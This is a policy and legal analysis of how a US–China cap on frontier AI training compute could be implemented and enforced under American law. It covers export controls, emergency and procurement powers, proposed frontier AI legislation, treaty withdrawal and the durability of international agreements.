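The Commerce Department has already used one such statute to take AI models off the market. On June 12, 2026, it applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because it is hard to identify which users of an online service are foreign. Conner (2026) reports in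 *The Many Open Questions* that both models were available again on July 1.

Export controls could do much to back up a training cap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. A later president could issue a similar rule at 10²⁴ FLOP and refuse the licenses. A company that trained a closed model above that threshold would lose its foreign customers, and perhaps its foreign engineers, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

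Export controls would not stop a company from training a model in Texas with American staff, because that exports nothing. The company could then use the model in its own research, which may be the use that worries Beijing most. Publishing the weights would probably violate the controls, but nobody could get them back. For this reason, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls work only at the right chokepoints.

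The export control act blocks most ordinary lawsuits, but a developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. Since 2024, courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies' readings, and they expect Congress to have clearly authorized agency decisions of great economic importance. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download.

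In the closest free-speech case, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the question never reached the Supreme Court.

### Emergency powers, defense production and procurement

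The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the rule that major decisions need clear authorization from Congress.

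The ruling leaves room for an AI order, because the act expressly lets presidents prohibit certain transactions but does not mention tariffs. A president could probably stop a Chinese company from renting American data centers for a run above the cap. The example run is harder to block because the company, its chips and its engineers are all in the United States, while the act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors in the company, but a court might find that connection too weak. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

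The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, is more useful for finding out about large AI training runs than for stopping them. Biden issued an executive order that used the act's power to collect information from industry to require developers to report such runs. Critics argued that Congress had meant that power for surveys of industry, and no court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. A president could try to use the same power to keep a promise to notify China of large runs. However, the act restricts disclosure of confidential business information collected under it, so passing the details to Beijing would need a further justification.

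The same act lets the president put defense orders first and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, a president could assign so much of the company's computing capacity to defense work that too little remained for the run. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense. Congress wrote the act to increase defense production, and judges would probably be skeptical of using it to make a company produce less.

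The government could use procurement to apply the cap, by requiring developers to stay below it in future contracts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security lets agencies end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. But a company could give up its federal business if it decided that a larger model was worth more.

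Courts also limit what a president can require through contract terms. Biden relied on a 1949 procurement law to require federal contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and several appeals courts ruled against him. Courts could raise the same objection to a condition on how a contractor trains models for its private customers. A condition on the models it sells to the government would be much safer legally.

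### A voluntary framework that works like a license

In May 2026 the White House planned a ceremony to sign an order on testing frontier models before release. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

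Trump signed a version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models the framework covers. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement, and developers can legally refuse to take part.

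Ten days later, Commerce issued its order against Anthropic. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for general release.

In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who directs the group's technology policy work, argues that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, and that they lacked explicit authority from Congress. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly delay a critic's model and approve a friend's. The Defense Department's long dispute with Anthropic, which it has tried to designate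 a "supply chain risk", makes that concern harder to dismiss.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, Conner lists basic unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question would directly affect a deal that involved joint testing with China. Heath (2026) makes a related objection in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

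A president could use the same methods to keep a promise to China. Officials could ask the leading developers to stay below the cap, and each developer would remember what happened to Anthropic. This might work for a while. But the framework concerns the release of finished models, and a company can train a model without releasing it. If a developer began the example run anyway, the government would have to use the powers described above, none of which clearly covers domestic training. Beijing would also have trouble relying on American rules it could not read.

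Suing would also be awkward. A company that agreed to a request has no order to challenge, and one that refused might prefer to settle quietly rather than fight its regulator in a long lawsuit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought the testing order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, conclude that stable AI policy will have to come from Congress.

### How Congress let inspectors into chemical plants

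The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for a deal that sends foreign inspectors to private American sites. It bans chemical weapons and requires companies that handle certain chemicals to declare them and admit inspectors. The Senate consented to it by 74 to 26 on April 24, 1997, and it took effect five days later.

Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. For nearly 18 months, the United States was obliged to open its chemical industry to inspection but had no law requiring companies to cooperate. The Commerce Department issued detailed regulations in December 1999, and inspections of commercial plants began in 2000. If Congress took as long to implement an AI cap, the company in the example could lawfully complete its 58-day run several times in the meantime.

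The statute gave the government serious penalties, including prison for anyone who makes or uses a chemical weapon. It also protected companies and the government in ways that made inspections weaker:

- The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.
- Samples may not leave the United States for analysis, which put one of the Senate's conditions into law.
- An owner may refuse to admit inspectors. The government must then get a warrant, and for a short-notice "challenge" inspection it needs the kind of probable cause that a criminal search requires.
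- Companies can sue the United States for certain harms that inspectors cause.

Some of these limits reflect the Constitution. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business without consent, except in a few closely regulated industries. The president's power to refuse a challenge inspection, however, conflicts with the convention, which gives governments no right to turn one away. Arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the American exceptions.

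No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure is largely untested. MIRI's draft would rely much more heavily on short-notice inspections. A judge could issue a warrant within the 24 hours the draft allows, but only if the government had specific evidence and was willing to show it to the judge. Some of that evidence might come from American spying on American companies' Chinese partners, or from Beijing's own intelligence services. Congress could ease the problem by making consent to inspection a condition of operating a large data center.

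The chemical weapons statute also shows the risk of copying a treaty's wording into criminal law. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for her unanimously, and most of the justices reasoned that Congress had not clearly meant to cover a local assault. The draft's restrictions on research would be much more open to this sort of dispute than a numerical compute cap, because a court would have to decide which improvements to an algorithm were crimes.

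### Proposals for a frontier AI law

No bill before Congress would implement an agreement with China, but several proposals would create institutions that such a bill could use. On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. It would require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties would help the government find a forbidden training run, but they would not limit training.

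The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would add rules on transparency and security testing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* treats it as an attempt to supply the accountability missing from Trump's order. The article also suggests that officials publish a compute or capability level that triggers review, while keeping their detailed tests classified. An agreement with China would need such a public threshold.

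Anthropic's own position has moved toward stronger controls. Its June 2026 framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked Congress to require published risk reports and independent evaluators. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay proposing five elements for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
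2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block releases and internal training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One option is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
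5. Further rules would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting a "well-defined administrative process" for any decision to block a model. The power to block comes closest to what a deal would require, since a regulator could stop a training run before it finished. But the regulator would have to show that the particular run was too dangerous, whereas under a compute cap it would only have to show that the run was too large.

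Amodei does not want a cap like MIRI's, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He supports coordinating with China on safety but also wants strict export controls on chips, which would rule out looser controls, the concession China is most likely to seek. He would let states pass stronger safety laws in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the federal law also implemented an agreement with China, Congress would need to keep state rules from obstructing inspections.

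*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot bear. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so requiring them would cost it less than it would cost rivals starting from nothing. Anthropic also voluntarily waits only 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, far less than the wait Amodei suggested for everyone.

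Some evidence counts against this objection. A waiting period most disadvantages the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also argued that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. The objection is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the thresholds or the licensed testers, but it does not show that the limits are unnecessary. It is weak against the 10²⁴ cap, which would restrict the largest developers first, but stronger against the approval required above 10²² FLOP, because a university or small company would face the same paperwork as OpenAI.

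Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that week. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

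A statute that carried out Trump's agreement with Xi would be more likely to pass than a purely domestic bill, because Trump would need it to keep his promise. Democrats in Congress could then make their votes conditional on changes to the informal licensing system, such as published rules and the right to appeal to a court.

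## How commitments end, and which forms last longer

A president can end most international commitments without a vote in Congress, even those that needed one to take effect. The legal form still affects how much warning the other country gets and how much of the commitment remains in US law afterwards.

### How each form ends

Most treaties have an exit clause, which a president uses by sending the other parties written notice. The treaty stays in force until the notice period ends. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, and NATO's founding treaty requires a year, as MIRI's draft would. A government can usually take back its notice before the period ends, as North Korea did in 1993 after giving notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law generally lets a country leave only if the other parties agree, if the parties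 originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies it.

Either the president or Congress can undo a congressional-executive agreement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) concluded that Donald Trump could leave NAFTA on six months' notice without further legislation. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, agrees that presidents can use the exit clauses in these agreements, as they do with treaties. Trump replaced NAFTA, so he never had to test that conclusion. But in January 2026 he took the United States out of the World Health Organization, which it had joined in 1948 under a joint resolution of Congress.

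Congress can repeal the statute behind an agreement, although the United States would still be bound by its promise to the other country. Congress has also ordered presidents to give notice that the United States is ending an agreement. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that directed the government to end a tax treaty and an aviation agreement with South Africa.

A president can end a sole executive agreement alone, following any exit terms it contains. A president can end a political commitment simply by announcing it, because such a commitment is not binding under domestic or international law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) explains. Trump left the Iran deal this way in a televised speech on May 8, 2018, and ordered officials the same day to begin restoring sanctions.

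### Can a president leave a treaty without Congress?

The Constitution describes how to make a treaty but not how to end one, and practice has changed. In 1798, when war with France looked likely, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with that country no longer bound the United States. For most of the 19th century, presidents gave notice after Congress or the Senate had authorized it, or sought approval afterwards. William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own in 1899, and during the 20th century presidents usually ended treaties this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

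The only case to reach the Supreme Court on whether a president can end a treaty alone came out of relations with China. In December 1978, Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing and, as Beijing had demanded, end the 1954 US defense treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial judge ruled that Carter could not end the treaty alone, but the appeals court ruled that he could.

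In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question, partly because the Constitution gave courts no standard for ending treaties. Justice Lewis Powell cast a fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. He thought the Court would have had a duty to resolve the conflict if Congress had done so.

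Most scholars now accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty when Congress is silent, if the treaty allows it. In 2020 the executive branch claimed a broader power over the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice of leaving, but on May 22 the Trump administration told Congress that it was giving notice immediately. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) defended this by arguing that the president has exclusive power to leave treaties, so Congress could not even impose a delay.

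Skipping the 120-day wait probably decided whether the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. If the administration had waited, it could not have given notice until about September 19, 2020, and the treaty's six-month notice period would have ended in March 2021. Joe Biden, who took office that January, could have canceled the notice. Instead, the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2020).

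Congress responded with Section 1250A of the 2024 defense authorization act, which forbids a president to suspend or leave NATO's founding treaty without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The section also bars spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees. It appears to be the first statute that prohibits a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally.

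If a president defied section 1250A, a court could not dismiss the case for Powell's reason. Presidential power would be at what Justice Jackson called its "lowest ebb," and the president would have to show that presidents alone can decide to leave a treaty. Government lawyers would probably cite the 2015 ruling on recognizing foreign states and compare leaving a treaty to firing an official whom the Senate had confirmed. Their opponents could answer that Congress regularly took part in ending treaties for a century. The claim of exclusive power is only six years old, which should weaken it with judges who give weight to long practice.

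Finding a plaintiff with the right to sue may be harder than winning on the merits. The Senate's version of section 1250A included a process for authorizing a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Private plaintiffs might rely on the many statutes that give companies and individuals rights connected to NATO. An AI treaty would have fewer likely plaintiffs, because most developers would benefit from the end of a training cap. If Congress copied section 1250A for an AI agreement, it would do well to restore the process for authorizing a lawsuit.

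### What stays in American law after a withdrawal

A president who leaves an agreement does not repeal the statutes that put it into effect, because only Congress can repeal a statute. Oona Hathaway bases her case for congressional-executive agreements partly on this point. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), she explains that a treaty's direct effect in American law ends when a president leaves it, while a statute can stay in force without the agreement. For example, a statute could lower tariffs under a trade deal and bar any increase without new legislation, even if the deal ended.

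Congress could do the same with AI. If the statute approving a deal capped American training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP until Congress decided otherwise, a later president could withdraw from the deal but would need a new statute to remove the cap.

Courts might decide that an ordinary implementing statute lapses when the United States withdraws from the agreement. Dorf on Law's *The US v Texas Oral Argument, the Cotton Letter, and NAFTA Withdrawal* (2016) uses a hypothetical trade agreement to show that a court could infer this from Congress's intent, since the act would have nothing left to implement. The article finds arguments on both sides and no Supreme Court decision on the question. Congress can avoid the doubt by specifying in the statute what happens after withdrawal. NAFTA's implementing act provided for some of its own provisions to end if the United States left, according to Public Citizen's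 *Presidential Authority to Terminate NAFTA Without Congressional Approval*.

Congress might well choose a similar clause for AI, because few members would want American developers to stay under a cap after China had abandoned its own. A compromise would keep the American cap for a year after a US withdrawal, but let the president suspend it sooner if the intelligence agencies certified that China had broken the deal.

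The advantage Hathaway describes is smaller than it looks, because a statute that implements a treaty could contain the same clause. Durability therefore depends more on how Congress writes the law than on the form of the agreement. A president who disliked a surviving cap could still weaken it by approving permits generously or declining to prosecute violators.

### How recent American commitments ended

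The most important recent cases include all the forms except a purely sole executive agreement. (The Paris Agreement is hard to classify, because Barack Obama relied partly on existing law and an earlier treaty to join it.)

| Commitment | Form | How US participation ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | Six months' notice, effective June 2002 | George W. Bush wanted to build missile defenses |
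| Iran deal | Political commitment | Announcement, May 2018 | Trump considered the terms too weak |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | Six months' notice, effective August 2019 | A Russian missile that violated the treaty |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty | Six months' notice, effective November 2020 | Alleged Russian violations |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | A year's notice, effective November 2020 and again January 2026 | Trump opposed its climate policy |
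| WHO membership | Joint resolution of Congress | A year's notice, effective January 2026 | Trump objected to its handling of COVID-19 and its cost |
| New START | Treaty | Expired February 5, 2026 | It allowed only one extension |

Trump has since moved to leave another Senate-approved treaty. On January 7, 2026, he ordered agencies to withdraw from dozens of international bodies and agreements, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Withdrawal from the convention requires a year's notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027. A lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from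 dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* called the legality of leaving such a treaty by memorandum "a very interesting" question.

A later president may be able to rejoin a treaty the United States has left without a new Senate vote. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original consent generally remains valid after a withdrawal. No court has ruled on this. The option would also be less useful for a two-party treaty, because China would have to agree to start again.

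Senate approval did not stop the United States from withdrawing from the ABM and INF treaties, but the ABM Treaty was in force for nearly 30 years and the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet medium-range land-based missiles, for 31. The United States left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, neither of which had Senate approval, under the next president, who was from the other party.

Bipartisan support from the start, rather than the treaty form, may explain why the ABM and INF treaties outlasted the Iran deal. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, while the Iran deal never had that kind of support. An unratified agreement can also last if both governments find it useful. The Senate never approved the second SALT treaty, yet Reagan, who had campaigned against it, kept broadly within its limits until late 1986.

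The United States' reasons for leaving security treaties would all apply to a US–China cap on AI. Bush left the ABM Treaty because it restricted a technology he wanted. The United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties after years of complaining that Russia was cheating. American officials also objected that the INF Treaty left China, which had never joined, free to build missiles that the United States could not. An AI cap would restrict a valuable technology, be hard to verify completely, and leave out any country that had not joined.

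New START, by contrast, expired in February 2026 without either the United States or Russia having to withdraw. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, and Biden used all five in 2021. He did not need another Senate vote because senators had already accepted the extension clause. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the two governments did not reach an agreement to do so.

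### Nyarko's study of how long agreements last

Individual cases can't separate the effect of an agreement's form from the circumstances that produced it, so in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* the legal scholar Julian Nyarko studied 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He traced each one through *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of current agreements, and counted it as ended when it disappeared from the list.

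He analyzed the data with survival methods, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. These methods estimate the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year. They can also include agreements that had not ended when the study stopped.

In Nyarko's study, treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president, and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. He suggests that presidents use a treaty as a kind of "pinky promise" to show that they are especially serious.

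Most executive agreements in the data rest on authority that Congress gave in advance, and these tend to end sooner than treaties. But agreements that Congress approved after signing may last about as long as treaties, as Cohen (2019) points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*. This second comparison matters most for AI, because a president could negotiate a major deal and then ask both houses to approve it. There have been few such agreements, however, so the estimate is uncertain.

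Governments choose the form of an agreement for reasons that can also affect how long it lasts. Presidents may use treaties when support is already broad, or the Senate may insist on treaties for subjects it expects to matter for decades. Such agreements would probably last longer whatever their form. Nyarko's controls account for some of this, but they cannot account for how much each party wanted a particular agreement. He is cautious about claiming that the form itself causes the difference in how long agreements last.

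Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, objects that an agreement's durability isn't the same as its reliability. An agreement may leave the list because the United States abandoned it, but also because the other country left, a better agreement replaced it, or it expired as planned. And an agreement that everyone ignores can stay on the list for years. Nyarko argues that governments may choose an early end date partly because they doubt each other, so a planned expiry can still reveal something about reliability. Swaine accepts that this is possible but doubts anyone can tell how often it happens.

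In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) makes the more damaging criticism that Nyarko left out how long the parties intended each agreement to last. Koremenos had a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to cover subjects with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term.

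Two countries can cooperate for a long time through a series of short agreements. Between the mid-1950s and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on surplus American farm goods, changing the products and quantities each time. In Nyarko's data, such a series would look like several failures.

Koremenos's other main example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, is closer to AI. Exporting countries accepted quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A fixed term let both groups sign, because they knew they could bargain again. Brazil's share of the quota fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. The United States and China might have a similar disagreement if China expected to catch up in AI and the United States wanted to preserve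 its lead.

Nyarko's study shows that treaties remain in force longer than executive agreements, but it gives little reason to expect a treaty on AI to outlast a statute that Congress passed after signing. The study excludes political commitments, and its data end before the withdrawals of Trump's two terms. Most of the agreements it covers also dealt with less contentious matters than a limit on a strategic technology.

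### Fixed terms and exit clauses for an AI agreement

Most proposals for limiting AI give little attention to how the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specified what success would look like. Their exit clauses mainly cover countries that want to leave before the goal has been met.

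Finke assumes a compute cap like the one in MIRI's draft, but with all NATO members and China taking part. The paper recommends four terms:

- The agreement would last five years.
- During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
- If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.
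- A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

Setting the conditions later makes sense because nobody yet knows how to define "safe enough." Finke considers several tests, each with problems. A council of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and a good record with smaller models proves little about larger ones. Finke also considers waiting for a single international project to take over frontier development, which would require more cooperation than governments may ever have attempted.

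A five-year term would always extend into another presidential term. If a deal took effect in July 2027, it would run until July 2032, and the president who took office in January 2029 would decide whether to renew it. A president who opposed the deal could let it expire, without the public withdrawal that ending a permanent agreement would require. Companies could also buy chips in preparation for the end date and lobby against renewal.

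The fixed cap would also weaken during those five years. If the trend estimated by Scher and colleagues continued, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would by the end allow models that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Limits on research might slow the trend, but negotiators would probably still need to lower the cap well before the agreement came up for renewal.

One way to keep an agreement from expiring is to have it renew automatically unless a government objects. Another is an extension clause like New START's, which would let the president extend the agreement for up to five years without a second Senate vote. Senators might resist such a clause for AI, since five years is a long time in the field and they would want to judge the results first.

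The length of notice matters more for AI than it did for missiles. After Bush left the ABM Treaty, the United States needed years to build even a limited defense. Under MIRI's draft, companies would keep their chips, so most of the hardware for a forbidden training run would already be in place. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours and reach 10²⁷, a thousand times the cap, in about four months.

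Finke chose four months' notice because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead. Such short notice would be a problem between the United States and China. A president who took office on January 20, 2029, and gave notice that day could free American developers from the cap by late May. Under MIRI's twelve-month notice period, developers would have to wait until January 2030, and China would have longer to negotiate or prepare.

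A US–China agreement could make ordinary withdrawal take a year but let either country suspend the cap sooner if there were evidence of a large training run outside the agreement. Under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, the country that wants to leave decides for itself whether such events have occurred. Negotiators would therefore have to define the evidence carefully, because a government that wanted to leave might otherwise invent an emergency.

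MIRI's rule that a departing country must first remove or disable its large chip clusters would prevent most of the damage from withdrawal, but it would be hard to enforce. A president determined to win an AI race would be unlikely to dismantle American data centers first, and China could not sue the president in an American court. The rule would deter withdrawal only if the president expected China to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force.

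Long notice also leaves time to bargain. In October 2018 Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, largely because the union's rates made it cheap to mail small packages from China to the United States. In September 2019 the union's members agreed to let countries set their own rates, and the United States stayed.

### How Beijing sees American promises

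Chinese officials have complained about American reliability for years. In June 2019, during the first trade war, the Chinese government published a white paper accusing the United States of backtracking three times in the negotiations. In one of its examples, the two governments agreed in a joint statement on May 19, 2018, to avoid a trade war, and ten days later the White House announced that it would go ahead with tariffs. American negotiators complained that China had withdrawn concessions from a nearly finished text in May 2019.

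In February 2023 China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which accuses the United States of abandoning agreements that no longer suit it. The paper is propaganda, but the withdrawals it lists did happen, including those from the Paris Agreement and the INF and Open Skies treaties. It does not distinguish Senate-approved treaties from other commitments. China has also rejected international obligations, including a 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea.

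Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019) that a reputation for keeping promises is one of the foundations of international leadership. He thinks Trump damaged the American reputation by leaving agreements.

An older dispute concerns the joint communiqué of August 1982, in which the Reagan administration told China that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Sales have continued since, and Beijing regularly accuses Washington of violating the communiqué. American officials reply that the promise depended on China's approach to Taiwan remaining peaceful. The communiqué sets no amounts or dates, so neither government can prove its case from the text.

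None of this shows that Chinese negotiators would insist on a treaty. Swaine examined three cases in which foreign governments had supposedly demanded Senate approval and found that the evidence mostly did not support the claim. American senators were the ones who insisted on the treaty form for the second SALT treaty and the 2002 nuclear agreement with Russia. Moscow wanted the 2002 agreement to be binding, but an agreement can be binding without Senate approval. Beijing might care more about being able to respond quickly if the United States left than about Senate approval. It could ask for a long notice period, or hold back some concessions until American limits had survived a change of president.
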